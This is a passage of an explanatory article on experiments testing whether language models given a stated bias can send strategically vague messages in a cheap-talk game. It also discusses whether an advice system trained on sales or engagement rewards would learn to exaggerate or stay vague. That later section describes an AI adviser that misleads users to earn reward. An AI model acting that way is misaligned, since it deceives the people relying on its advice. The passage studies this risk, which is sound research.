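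### Whether the models could play the equilibrium

The models might have been honest because they couldn't work out how to be strategically vague. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models that equilibrium messages correspond to intervals and how many intervals the best equilibrium has, but not where the intervals' boundaries are. They then counted the messages that gave the correct interval containing the true state.

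Gemini 3.5 Flash did this in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20 to 64 percent, and the four older models almost never did. At a bias of 0.04, GPT-5.5's messages changed at states of about 0.180 and 0.512, almost exactly at the equilibrium boundaries of 0.18 and 0.51.

A second test gave the models a false number of intervals, two more than any equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated a true equilibrium interval in 9 to 35 percent of its messages, which suggests that it sometimes worked out the equilibrium itself. No other model did so in more than 2 percent. GPT-5.5 tended to accept the false number and sent labels such as "Interval 9", so its success with the correct number may show only that it can construct intervals on request. The formula for the boundaries is standard, and any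 of the models may have learned it in training.

The researchers nearly reached the wrong conclusion about these abilities. Their original program extracted the first number from each message and fitted one straight line from those numbers to the states. This worked for the ordinary prompts, where nearly every message was a single number. With the hint, however, the same model might send "Interval 7" in one message and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" in another. The program extracted 7 and 0.51 and treated them as values on the same scale.

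As a result, GPT-5.5 seemed to use only two intervals at a bias of 0.01, with an information score of 0.170, even though 80 percent of its messages stated the exact seven-interval equilibrium. The researchers found the error by reading the messages. They then wrote a separate rule for each type of message, which raised the count to six intervals and the score to 0.540, close to the equilibrium's 0.529. They also corrected their method for counting intervals, which as first planned could never find more than two. Their counts of correctly stated intervals don't depend on either program.

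Some of the models, then, could play the equilibrium but didn't unless prompted. That is weak evidence of a commitment to honesty, because being vague would have increased their losses. The statistical program learns how a model uses its messages, so at a bias of 0.01 a model that reveals everything loses only 0.0001 on average, compared with 0.0034 for one that follows the equilibrium. When the researchers gave the models the correct number of intervals, the models' own losses rose in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do if being vague improved their payoffs.

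### Whether the extra information would last

A bias stated in a prompt is also different from a goal acquired in training. The models in this test were told they wanted a slightly higher action, but they were not rewarded for getting one. A company that trains an advice system on sales or engagement rewards it whenever a message increases them, so the system is more like the learning algorithms. If exaggerating further or being vague earned more reward, training could make the system do it, even if the same model's messages had been easy to interpret before.

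A principal also needs to know the bias to subtract it. The statistical program could compare messages with the true states, but someone who asks an AI system which product to buy may never learn what the best choice was. Believing the advice is still fairly safe if the bias is small and the system adds it only once. The danger grows if the system exaggerates more because it expects users to discount its advice.

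Some evidence suggests that advisers exaggerate more with practice. In an experiment in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two competing advisers sent messages to the same principal, who didn't know exactly what either of them wanted. The advisers revealed more than equilibrium predicts, but their exaggeration grew over time and communication broke down. Competition and uncertainty about the advisers' goals may have caused this, since Cai and Wang saw no such trend with a single adviser whose bias was common knowledge.

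The simulations suggest that the outcome depends heavily on whether the principal or the agent adapts faster. Calvano and colleagues' principal kept up with every change and did better than in equilibrium, while Condorelli and Furlan's slower principal matched the best equilibrium or did worse. In many real cases the agent may adapt faster, because an AI system can learn from millions of conversations while each user sees only a few. Calvano and colleagues haven't analysed that case, but they expect the agent to overcorrect for behaviour that has already changed, making its messages more extreme, and communication may collapse into babbling.
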